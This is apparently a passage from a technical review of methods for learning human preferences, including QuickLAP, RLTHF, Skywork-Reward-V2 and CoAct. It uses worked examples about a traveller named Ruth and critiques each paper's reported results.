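OPEN limits people to one-bit answers so that its formula can use them. Robotics researchers have tried to keep the formula while letting people answer in their own words. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a person one robot movement and ask how it should change. The person might say "move farther from the stove". In user studies, learning from this feedback raised people's ratings by an average of 23.9% over learning from comparisons, and was 11.3% more time-efficient. Using a measure of information to choose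 which movements to show, instead of choosing at random, improved ratings by another 8.31%. The method needs training in advance on pairs of movements with descriptions of how they differ.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids that training by having GPT-4o interpret the remark. The system also uses the person's physical correction. Suppose Ruth is in a partly self-driving car that passes too close to some traffic cones. She turns the wheel and says, "Stay away from the cones!" Her swerve moves the car away from the cones, but also away from the centre of the lane. A program that learned only from the steering would infer that she cares more about avoiding cones and less about staying in lane.

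QuickLAP sends GPT-4o the remark together with the change that the swerve made to each feature. GPT-4o first marks the features that the remark concerns. In a second call, it suggests a change to each feature's weight, μ, and gives its confidence in that suggestion, *m*, from 0 to 1. The program then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + (σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

Here Δ is the amount by which the correction changed the feature. The variance σ² describes how far off GPT-4o's suggestion is likely to be, and it shrinks as confidence rises:

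σ² = k² × ((1 − m) / (m + ε))²

The constant k adjusts the balance between the two signals, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Λ describes how strongly the program keeps a weight near its old value. It is low for features that the remark concerns and extremely high for the others, so Ruth's remark about cones barely changes the lane weight.

The table shows the calculation for the cone weight with k and Λ both set to 1, the values that Abi Nader and colleagues use to illustrate the rule. GPT-4o suggests raising the weight by 2. In the fourth column, Ruth steers away from the cones (Δ = 0.5), and in the last column she steers towards them by mistake (Δ = −0.5).

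| GPT-4o's confidence | Multiplier on the steering | Multiplier on the remark | Change in weight, steering away | Change in weight, steering towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | +0.59 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.94 | +1.91 | +1.85 |

The mistake in the last column happened in one of the user studies, when a participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering into its path. With the numbers in the table, the remark outweighs the steering whenever GPT-4o's confidence is above one third. But the rule only averages the two signals and doesn't check which one is mistaken. If GPT-4o were confident and wrong, the rule would override correct steering. Abi Nader and colleagues did not measure how often contradictions are resolved correctly.

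As in MAPLE, the program may also count the same information twice, because GPT-4o sees the effects of the steering before it proposes a change. But in simulation, GPT-4o interpreted vague phrases like "Careful!" much less accurately without the context. The context also helped when a participant's "cone" came out as "coin", since the scene contained a cone and no coins.

According to the paper's abstract, QuickLAP reduces error by more than 70%. In the driving simulator, this held in the two simplest scenes, with reductions of 70% and 87% compared with steering alone. In the two busier scenes, which had other cars on the road, the reductions were 23% and 35%. Even the remark "Be careful" nearly halved the average error, from 0.51 to 0.28, and "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17.

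Two studies then tested QuickLAP with people. In the first, 12 expert users corrected a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object around a block. In the second, 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals. Each driver tried QuickLAP, a version that learned from steering alone, and a version that used only GPT-4o's suggested changes. The error was the squared distance between the learned and correct weights, after rescaling both.

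With the experts, as in the simulations, both versions that used language did better than physical corrections alone, and there was little difference between them. With the non-experts, the complete system had significantly lower error than either alternative. These participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any feature on the program's list, and their steering supplied the missing information. Someone who had seen only the simulations might have dropped the physical signal as unnecessary.

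The non-experts also ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives. They rated it as more understandable and collaborative than learning from steering alone, but did not find it significantly easier to use. Recording a remark, transcribing it and calling GPT-4o twice took about three to six seconds in all, so a remark about one cone is more likely to help with the next cone than with that one.

In both studies, the researchers first showed participants the behaviour they wanted the machine to learn. This gave the researchers a correct answer to measure against, but it meant that participants already knew the goal they were passing on. Ruth, however, may not know how much extra distance she wants from a cone until she has seen a few attempts.

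### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

Merker and colleagues also gave their participants the goals in advance. Their robot arm flattens its prior for features that demonstrations neglected. It can explain what it is asking about, as in "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then ask the person to focus on that.

Their headline result is an improvement of up to 30.8% over standard active querying. That figure comes from one simulated case, after four questions. In that case, a robot carried a utensil past a stove, and the demonstrations did not reflect the distance to a nearby person or whether the utensil pointed at that person. It was the largest gap in 20 such cases, and the average gap after five questions was less than half as large.

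The user study tested the flattened prior and the explanations, both separately and together. Each of the 12 participants answered questions under four conditions: neither, the prior only, explanations only, and both. The 20 movements the robot ranked highest were then scored using the correct weights. After ten questions, the prior alone and explanations alone improved the scores by similar amounts, and using both improved them most. Participants rated their workload at about 25 out of 100 without explanations and about 17 with them, but they did not significantly prefer having explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing all of them.

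No language model took part in the user study, and the explanation was a fixed sentence with the feature's name filled in. In the simulations, GPT-5.2 decided by a majority of ten votes whether each feature was irrelevant, and the program held the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The model had to judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary for the task. For a robot carrying coffee across a table, the distance to a bowl might well seem irrelevant. But if the bowl belonged to Ruth's grandmother, Ruth would disagree, and the robot would start with a prior that the distance didn't matter to her.

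### The average person and one person

A language model can often predict what most people would choose without knowing what a particular person would choose. Suppose that 80 out of 100 passengers prefer the faster train and 20 prefer the cheaper one. If a model simulates each passenger by picking the faster train at random 80% of the time, the overall split of its choices will almost match the real one, but it will be right about a given passenger only 68% of the time. If it always picks the faster train, it will be right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 passengers who prefer the cheaper one.

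The participants in GATE disagreed about as much as these passengers. Li and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the group's answers to each test case averaged 0.77 bits, where 0 bits means that everyone agreed and 1 bit means an even split. This implies that always guessing the majority's answer would have predicted individual answers correctly between about 62% and 78% of the time. A raw accuracy of 75% would therefore not have shown that GPT-4 had learned anything from the interview.

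*Digital twins* offer a more direct test. A researcher gives a language model detailed information about a real person, asks it to answer new questions as that person would, and compares its answers with the person's own. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that this information helped the models tell people apart. For each question, the study measured the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. Random answers gave a correlation of 0.001, and a model with no information about the person gave 0.080. The twins' correlation was higher but still modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

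An earlier study of digital twins found a much higher correlation, but it used a different calculation, comparing each twin with its person across many questions. The next table shows why this calculation makes the twins look more accurate than they are. Ruth and another reader, Amir, rate their interest in four articles from 1 to 10. For each article, a model predicts the same rating for both of them, which is the average of their two ratings.

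| | Cooking | Travel | Politics | Tennis | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Amir | 7 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Prediction for both | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | – |

The model predicts the same preferences for everyone, so its predictions can't show which of the two readers is keener on politics. It would recommend travel over politics to Ruth, who prefers politics. Its predictions still seem to fit both readers well, because both like cooking more than tennis, as does the average reader. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses both calculations, one to measure differences between people and the other to measure the pattern of answers within one person. The comparison between people is the more demanding test for a program that has to serve Ruth in particular.

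A similar problem appears when models try to infer personality from people's writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models could have a low average error on personality questionnaires while staying close to what they would have predicted for people in general. The clearest exceptions came from GPT-4, and only for certain traits. Most people score near the middle of such scales, so a prediction near the middle is rarely far off. The largest errors fall on the people who differ most from the average, and there are too few of them to raise the average error much. The study tested predictions of questionnaire scores, not choices between options, but a prior that stays close to the average would have the same effect on a recommendation.

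People don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used data from participants who had answered the same 17 tasks on two occasions. If Ruth repeats her own answer only 80% of the time, a model that matches her 72% of the time reaches 90% of her own consistency.

GATE and OPEN avoid part of this problem by measuring how much GPT-4's predictions improve from a starting point. The first prediction already includes whatever GPT-4 could guess about people in general. But some of the improvement could still come from learning about the task rather than the person. If GPT-4 began with the wrong idea of what people usually accept, one person's answers about email addresses might improve its predictions for everyone. A stricter test would be to predict Ruth's choices from Amir's interview.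 If that worked as well as using Ruth's own interview, hers would have taught the model nothing specific to her.

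## People correct a language model's likely errors (RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2)

An interview suits a program that serves one person, but a company training a chatbot may need labels for a hundred thousand comparisons. If a language model drafts all the labels and the company can afford to have people check only one in fifteen, the company has to guess which labels are wrong.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, make that guess with a reward model. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.) A language model first labels every pair, using a description of the task, the customer's criteria for a good response and sometimes a few worked examples. The program trains a reward model on those labels. It then goes back over the same pairs and calculates a gap for each one:

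gap = r(response the language model chose) − r(response it rejected)

A large positive gap means that the reward model strongly agrees with its training label. A small or negative gap makes the label suspect. A reward model can contradict its own training data because it has to fit tens of thousands of labels with a single reward function. It learns the patterns that most labels share, and a label that goes against those patterns gets a negative gap. A gap near zero suggests that neither response has much of what the reward model has learned to reward.

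### The loop on six pairs

Suppose a language model has read that money is tight for Ruth and has labelled thousands of pairs of train journeys on her behalf. The reward model trained on these labels gives 1 point for every £10 saved and half a point for every change avoided. It ignores departure time because the language model did. The table shows six of the pairs, sorted by gap.

| Pair | Language model chose | Language model rejected | Gap | What the program does | Gap in the next round |
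|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20, one change | £65, direct | +4.0 | Keeps the label | +3.0 |
| 2 | £18, direct, 5 a.m. | £40, direct, 9 a.m. | +2.2 | Keeps the label | +2.2 |
| 3 | £30, direct | £46, direct | +1.6 | Keeps the label | +1.6 |
| 4 | £35, one change | £51, direct | +1.1 | Leaves the pair out of the next training set | +0.1 |
| 5 | £42, direct | £30, one change | −0.7 | Asks Ruth | +0.3 |
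| 6 | £60, direct | £31, direct | −2.9 | Reverses the label | +2.9 |

Down the list, the gaps fall quickly, level off and then fall quickly again. The program looks for the two bends in this curve. The first, the *elbow*, is at pair 2 and marks the end of the strong agreement. The second, the *knee*, is at pair 4, and the labels beyond it are the most likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues treat both points as rough estimates.

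The program reverses a label without asking anyone if the reward model's gap for that pair is far enough below zero. The cut-off is the elbow's gap with its sign changed, here −2.2. Pair 6 has a gap of −2.9, so the program reverses its label and the gap becomes +2.9. People start labelling at the cut-off and work back towards the knee, so Ruth gets pair 5. She says the language model's label was right, because she would pay £12 to avoid changing trains.

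The next training set contains the pairs up to the elbow, the human answers and some of the pairs between the elbow and the knee. A setting called the back-off ratio controls how far short of the knee the program stops, and here it stops after pair 3. The program also includes four copies of each human answer so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh it. Suppose Ruth's answer, along with others like it, raises the value of avoiding a change to 1.5 points. Pair 4 now has the smallest gap, so Ruth gets it next. Pair 2 hasn't moved, so the program has no reason to ask Ruth about it, even though she would never take a train at 5 a.m.

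### Accuracy round by round

Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of 161,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the loop on a random quarter of each. Every round added human answers for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The table shows how often the reward model predicted the correct answer on separate test pairs when the loop started from GPT-4o-mini's labels.

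| Round | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF, no human answers | TL;DR | TL;DR, no human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 79.9% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 74.8% | 80.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 84.7% | 73.5% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 74.8% | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 75.7% | 83.7% | 75.2% |

The loop achieved almost nothing without human answers, but it also needed the extra copies and the back-off. When Xu and colleagues removed both, accuracy after five rounds was only 75.8% on HH-RLHF and 76.0% on TL;DR. Spreading the questions over several rounds instead of asking them all at once improved accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points.

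The main results start from labels by the larger GPT-4o. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human answers for 6% of the dataset (about 9,700 answers). On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with answers for 7% (about 6,500). The loop ran on only a quarter of the data, so these answers covered about 24% and 28% of the pairs it used. The resulting reward model then labelled the whole dataset, and a new reward model trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR. With human answers for 6% of the dataset, each targeted answer improved accuracy more than an answer on a randomly chosen pair did, by a factor of 15.9 on HH-RLHF and 5.3 on TL;DR.

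### Where the human answers came from

These experiments used labels already stored in the datasets instead of collecting new human answers. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the labels it contradicted, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. They used the edited labels both as the human answers and as the oracle.

They took the idea from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which reports that reward models improved on held-out data after the team reversed the 20% of labels with the weakest support. Xu and colleagues argue that overworked annotators make many mistakes and would make fewer if they had fewer pairs to label. That is plausible, but the editing makes the test easier. Real people would sometimes give answers that no reward model could have predicted, and the editing removed most of those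 from the stored answers. It also required the full set of human labels, so a company with only 6% of them could not repeat it. The experiments show that a small number of well-chosen answers can help a lot when those answers are unusually consistent, but they don't establish that 6% or 7% would be enough with fresh answers from real annotators.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen chatbot on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the resulting chatbot's responses over those of a version that had learned only from example responses.

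| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human answers on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, edited | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF beat even the full set of edited human labels. Xu and colleagues credit their filtering, which keeps many doubtful pairs out of the reward model's training data. The reward model then labels every pair by the same standard, whereas a human dataset mixes the standards and mistakes of many annotators. The two rows for human labels support this explanation, since editing a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels by machine raised the win rate by 4.7 points. The judge was a language model and might favour labels that began with a language model, but the labels from GPT-4o alone did worst on both datasets. RLTHF's leads of 2.4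 and 2.1 points over the edited labels are modest evidence, because with 4,000 test prompts, chance could easily shift the difference between two rows by a point.

### Reversing a label or dropping the pair

Reversing labels automatically did worse in an independent test. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data without asking people, using four datasets. One method used the same kind of reward gap as RLTHF and either dropped the pairs with the smallest gaps or reversed their labels. Yeh and Li then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cleaned data and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

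Dropping the pairs raised the average score on three of the four datasets, while reversing the labels lowered it on three. On HH-RLHF, the score was 6.00 without cleaning, 6.33 after dropping and 5.25 after reversing. The scores after cleaning are biased upward, because Yeh and Li tried cut-offs from 10% to 40% and reported the best one.

To find out why reversing labels did badly, they read 50 pairs that another method had marked as unreliable. Many of the prompts were vague or contained only a greeting, and the responses to such prompts were usually generic or made up. Reversing the label doesn't help when both responses are poor. Some of the other marked labels were correct, and reversing them introduced new errors.

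The method that marked these pairs flagged a label when more than half of six public reward models contradicted it. Dropping those pairs gave the highest average score on all four datasets. RLTHF reverses only the labels with the most negative gaps, so it may do less damage than a method that reverses a fixed share. But it relies on a single reward model trained on the same labels it checks.

### Errors that look like agreement

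The gap shows whether a label fits the pattern of the other labels, so it can miss systematic errors. If the language model always picks the cheaper train, whatever the hour, the reward model learns to do the same, and the wrong labels get large positive gaps. The better the reward model learns the mistake, the less likely a person is to see those labels. This could happen with length. Mikhailov and colleagues found that most language models favoured the longer answer more often than people did, and a reward model can easily learn that preference.

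Automatic reversal can make this worse. Suppose the language model correctly labelled a £40 journey at 9 a.m. as better than a £15 one at 5 a.m. The gap would be −2.5, below the cut-off of −2.2, so the program would reverse the correct label without asking Ruth.

RLTHF includes one safeguard against mistakes that the reward model has learned well. Before the first round, people check a small sample of the labels with which the reward model agrees most strongly, where such mistakes are likely to appear. The check should catch a language model that has misunderstood the whole task, for instance by labeling detailed summaries as better when the customer wants short ones. The customer can then rewrite the prompt. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the check never found such a problem.

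The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs from HH-RLHF. If a bias had made 10% of the most confident labels wrong, people would disagree with about 16 of the 160. The resulting 90% agreement rate would look excellent, because human labellers agree with one another much less often. A mistake that affected one confident label in 200 would have a 45% chance of not appearing in the sample.

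It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from about 75% to 90%, so the loop corrected most of GPT-4o's mistakes, perhaps including some that leaned one way. But the average doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are scattered or concentrated on one kind of prompt. When Xu and colleagues started with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and used 10% human answers, the final accuracy was within half a percentage point of the GPT-4o version. This suggests that RLTHF can handle more mistakes, but the experiment didn't test mistakes that all lean the same way.

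Some researchers use more than the reward gap to find suspect labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each label is reversed from several features of the pair, including the lengths of the two responses. Such a program could learn to flag labels that favour the longer answer, but only because someone chose to include length. *Targeting Misalignment* describes a method in which people judge cases where the reward model conflicts with the chatbot being trained, and reports that this helped even when the reward model was biased. The method would still miss a bias that both models share. A simpler safeguard would be to have people label some random pairs with large reward gaps in every round, which would give pair 2 a chance of reaching Ruth.

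### Searching from the human labels outwards (Skywork-Reward-V2)

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looks for mistakes by comparing the reward model's predictions with human labels instead of with the model's own training labels. A bias the reward model learned from a language model then counts as an error, as long as the human-labelled pairs include cases where the bias matters.

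Skywork-Reward-V2 gathered 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the comparisons included prompts or responses written by language models. The first stage covered fewer than a million comparisons and ran for eight rounds. People checked one set of labels, called *gold*, and language models produced a larger set, called *silver*. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.

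The test results determined which pairs to label next. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the system fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When the reward model gave the correct answer a probability *p* above one half, the system fetched 8 × (1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up. For example, it fetched four pairs when *p* was 0.6 and one when *p* was 0.9. Several language models then labelled the fetched pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples, and the system combined their labels.

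Suppose one of the gold labels records that Ruth prefers a 9 a.m. train to a cheaper one at 5 a.m. A reward model that scored trains only on price would get this pair wrong. The system would then fetch similar pairs and give Ruth's answer to the language models that label them.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. If a pair's existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage, the system kept the label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels. It kept a pair if the existing label matched this model's prediction and also matched either the language models' judgment or the first reward model's prediction. In total, the system kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

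The second stage keeps labels based on agreement, so it could keep shared mistakes, just as RLTHF can. Liu and colleagues therefore had people judge random samples of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of the two reward models' decisions to keep a label and 92% of their decisions to reverse one. With two older public reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. Human-checked training data thus made the filter much better at picking which labels to reverse. These figures don't show whether the 14% of kept labels that people rejected had anything in common.

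Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labelling over about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The paper reports only that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The team averaged 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, which would come to about 80,000 to 120,000 over nine months.

### What the people contributed

Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The best one trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Most of the benchmark labels came from automatic methods, but the team also tested against a private set of human judgments. The reward model trained on the 26 million pairs agreed with 81.2% of these, compared with 74.3%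 for GPT-4o.

One of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, tests for a systematic error, a preference for style over substance. In its hard cases, the worse response has the more appealing style. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92.1% on easy cases to 54.0% on hard ones, while the new 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%.

To measure the human contribution, Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds of the first stage with language models and reward models doing all the filtering. The table shows average benchmark scores from an early version of the data.

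| How the team filtered the data | After eight rounds | With discarded labels reversed and added |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 | – |
| Language models and reward models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points without the reversed labels and 8.5 points with them. The reversed labels added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, which may help explain why Yeh and Li found reversal harmful. The human contribution may be larger than the table shows, because the automatic version reused pairs that the full system had gathered with the help of human labels.

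People working alone contributed much less. In a separate test of one round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. They raised it by 1.1 points with a language model's notes on what a good response should contain, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code. The annotators still had to make the final decision themselves.

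The annotators judged each pair by a written guideline, not by what they liked. They gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. Language models with human examples in their prompts reproduced 93% of the gold labels on objective questions but 84% on subjective ones, and Ruth's dislike of early trains is subjective.

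## The model's consistent answers and an expert's labels (CoAct)

A language model can partly check its answer to a question with one right answer by trying the question several times. If it solves a problem eight times and gets the same number six times, that number is more likely to be right than one it reached once. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, use this *self-consistency* to decide which labels a model can supply for itself and which pairs it should send to an oracle. (The lead author is not the Xu of RLTHF.) CoAct trains language models to solve maths and physics problems, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the oracle in place of a human expert.

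### From eight attempts to a preference pair

Suppose a problem asks what Ruth pays for a £40 ticket after 20% off and then a further 10% off the reduced price. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness in each. Five end at £28.80, which is correct. Two end at £28 because they add the discounts together, and one ends at £30. CoAct takes a solution with the most frequent answer as the preferred response and one with the least frequent answer as the rejected response. The pair's consistency score is the share of solutions that reached the preferred answer, here 5/8.

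The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which used it without an oracle. Two rounds of training on such pairs raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model, from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on the correct answers instead gave 64.3%.

The system also needs a threshold for votes, because two out of eight is too few to count as a consensus. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Prasad and colleagues measured how much more often the preferred solution was right than the rejected one. With almost no threshold, they had 6,700 pairs and a difference of 18 percentage points. Requiring half the votes left 1,800 pairs and raised the difference to 57 points, and requiring 70% left 700 pairs and raised it to 68. The threshold of half the votes produced the best model. CoAct requires four votes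 out of eight for the maths datasets and five for physics.

### Where the oracle labels go

In each round, the system draws a batch of problems and sends 300 pairs to the oracle. Half of these are the least consistent pairs below the threshold. The system drops the other pairs below the threshold.

The remaining 150 come from above the threshold, where the model seems sure. Suppose it had added the discounts together in seven of its eight solutions. The wrong answer, £28, would then have a score of 7/8, higher than the correct answer had in the first example. To find pairs like this, CoAct represents each problem by the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers, and measures its distance to the nearest problem for which the oracle confirmed the model's label in the previous round. CoAct sends the pairs with the greatest distances to the oracle, on the assumption that consistent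 mistakes happen on unfamiliar material.

This way of selecting pairs was good at finding errors. In the last round with Llama3-8B, GPT-5 found errors in 83% of the selected pairs on GSM8K, 87% on MATH and 84% in physics. The rate was 70% to 74% for the least consistent pairs above the threshold, and far lower for randomly chosen pairs.

If GPT-5's label differs from the original, the system reverses the pair. But GPT-5 only chooses between the two solutions, so when both are wrong, the model still isn't trained on a correct one. Consistent pairs that don't go to the oracle keep the model's own label.

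CoAct also uses the confirmed pairs to generate new problems that the model can probably solve. It shows the model several problems that the model answered consistently and whose answers GPT-5 marked as correct, then asks it to write a similar one. The model solves each new problem eight times, and CoAct adds the pair to the training data if it meets the threshold. CoAct may have few examples to build on, since an error rate of 83% leaves only about 26 confirmed pairs out of 150. Even so, new problems made up most of the physics data. The first round started with a batch of 500 problems, and Llama3-8B trained on 1,421 pairs, so at least 921 pairs came from problems it had written.

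CoAct then trains the model on all the pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and adjusts the language model to make each preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. CoAct adds a term that also raises the preferred response's own probability, so if a majority answer is wrong, training can directly make it more probable. The updated model then starts the next round.

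### Four rounds with two models

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds with Llama3-8B and with Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba that was much better at these problems from the start. They compared CoAct with four other ways of choosing 300 pairs for the oracle each round. One chose pairs at random, and the other three each used a different measure of the model's uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

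| Model and dataset | Before training | Best rival, round 4 | CoAct, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The paper claims a lead of 4 to 8 percentage points over the strongest rival, but the leads in its results range from 0.3 to 4.8 points. The physics test has only 156 problems, so Llama3-8B's 1.1-point lead amounts to fewer than two problems. On GSM8K, all five methods brought Qwen3-4B to within 1.3 points of one another, probably because it had little left to learn. It had more room to improve on MATH, where CoAct's lead was the largest in the table.

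After one round of training on MATH, Llama3-8B solved 8.5% of the problems with CoAct and 11.0% to 11.4% with the rival methods. CoAct was still behind random choice after the second round and took the lead in the third. Xu and colleagues attribute the slow start to the weak initial model. A model that solves fewer than one problem in twenty will often give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives Llama3-8B's accuracy after four rounds.

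| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels only | 36.38% | 11.95% | 13.53% |
| Oracle labels and new problems | 39.85% | 13.34% | 13.89% |
| Oracle labels and the model's own labels | 41.23% | 12.12% | 15.21% |
| All three | 43.58% | 14.46% | 15.97% |

With only oracle labels, CoAct's way of choosing pairs did no better than the other methods. It scored 36.38% on GSM8K, where the best of the others scored 39.41%, and it did slightly worse than random choice on MATH. CoAct's advantage therefore comes from its extra training data. For GSM8K, it trained Llama3-8B on 865 to 1,065 pairs a round, while the other methods used 300. Its choice of pairs may still help in the full system by keeping some of the mistakes the model makes consistently out of that extra data.

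The table has no row without an oracle, so it can't show what the 1,200 oracle labels added. Prasad and colleagues' result suggests that self-labelling can substantially improve accuracy on GSM8K. Their scores aren't directly comparable with CoAct's, because they tested each model on its most likely answer, whereas CoAct's tests drew answers at random.

### GPT-5 with the answers in front of it

No person labelled a pair in these experiments, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Human-AI Synergy". In the main runs, GPT-5's task was closer to grading than to expressing a preference, because it received the correct solution to every problem and was told to prefer the correct response if only one was correct, and otherwise the one with better reasoning.

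Xu and colleagues also tried withholding the solutions from GPT-5, and the trained models did about as well. They conclude that a powerful language model can effectively replace human labellers, but the evidence better supports a narrower claim, that GPT-5 can usually recognise a correct answer to these problems without being shown it. The paper acknowledges that all its tasks have objective answers.

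An expert can't look up the right answer to a question of taste. If a program asked a language model eight times which train Ruth would like, it might get the average passenger's choice every time, and GPT-5 might well make the same guess. CoAct's results support sending an expert both the uncertain cases and the unusual confident ones when the expert can tell which answer is right, but they don't show that the same signals would find the cases where a model has wrongly predicted Ruth's preference.

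In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo compare chatbot answers and checked its confidence against how often it agreed with the majority of human annotators. Its confidence and its agreement rate differed by about 22 percentage points on average, and the model was usually overconfident. The gap fell to about 10 points when the researchers prompted the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the results. Even then, given one comparison the model got right and one it got wrong, its confidence was higher on the right one only 72% of the time.

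Jung and colleagues therefore used 500 human-labelled comparisons of summaries to find a confidence threshold above which the model would agree with people at least 90% of the time. This method met the 90% target in 91% of 1,000 trials, and the system gave no judgment on 44% of the comparisons. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever its confidence reached 90% met the target in only 42% of trials. A program that serves one person would need labels from that person, and Ruth has agreed to answer only ten questions.

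### How much a noisy label is worth

CoAct's paper includes a theorem about mixing a few clean labels with many noisy ones. If a fraction *e* of the model's labels are wrong, each counts as (1 − 2e)² of a clean label. With N_o oracle labels and N_m model labels, the total is worth

effective number of clean labels = N_o + N_m × (1 − 2e)²

The theorem then compares two trained models by their *gap*, the amount by which each falls short of the best possible reward:

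gap with oracle labels only / gap with both ≥ √(1 + N_m × (1 − 2e)² / N_o)

To see where the square comes from, suppose A is better than B and 100 labels compare them. With no errors, A leads by 100. With 25% errors, A gets 75 labels and B gets 25, so the lead falls to 50. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels, because random variation shrinks only with the square root of their number. The table gives the results for 300 clean labels and 3,000 model labels.

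| Error rate of the model labels | Value of one model label | Value of all 3,000, in clean labels | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3,000 | 3.32 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1,920 | 2.72 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 750 | 1.87 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 120 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

CoAct's figures fall between the second and third rows. In the last round on GSM8K, GPT-5 agreed with about 81% of the labels produced from Llama3-8B's consistency. The training data included 734 pairs without an oracle label. At an error rate of 19%, these pairs are equivalent to about 280 clean labels under the formula. Adding them to the 300 oracle labels nearly doubles the total and gives an improvement factor of 1.4.

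However, the proof in the appendix doesn't establish these factors. It derives an upper limit for each gap and divides one limit by the other to get the factor of 1.87, but the true gaps could have a different ratio. Similarly, if one train is never more than 60 minutes late and another is never more than 30, the first isn't necessarily twice as late today.

The appendix first proves that a noisy label carries *at most* (1 − 2e)² of a clean label's information, but later treats this share as exact. It is exact for near-ties, where clean answers split evenly. The share is smaller for clear pairs, such as a correct solution and a wrong one, because random errors add a lot of variation to answers that were almost unanimous. If clean labels favour the better option 95% of the time, then by the appendix's own formula a label with a 25% error rate is worth only 6% of a clean one. If all the pairs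 were this clear, 3,000 model labels would be worth about 180 clean ones, and the factor would fall from 1.87 to 1.26.

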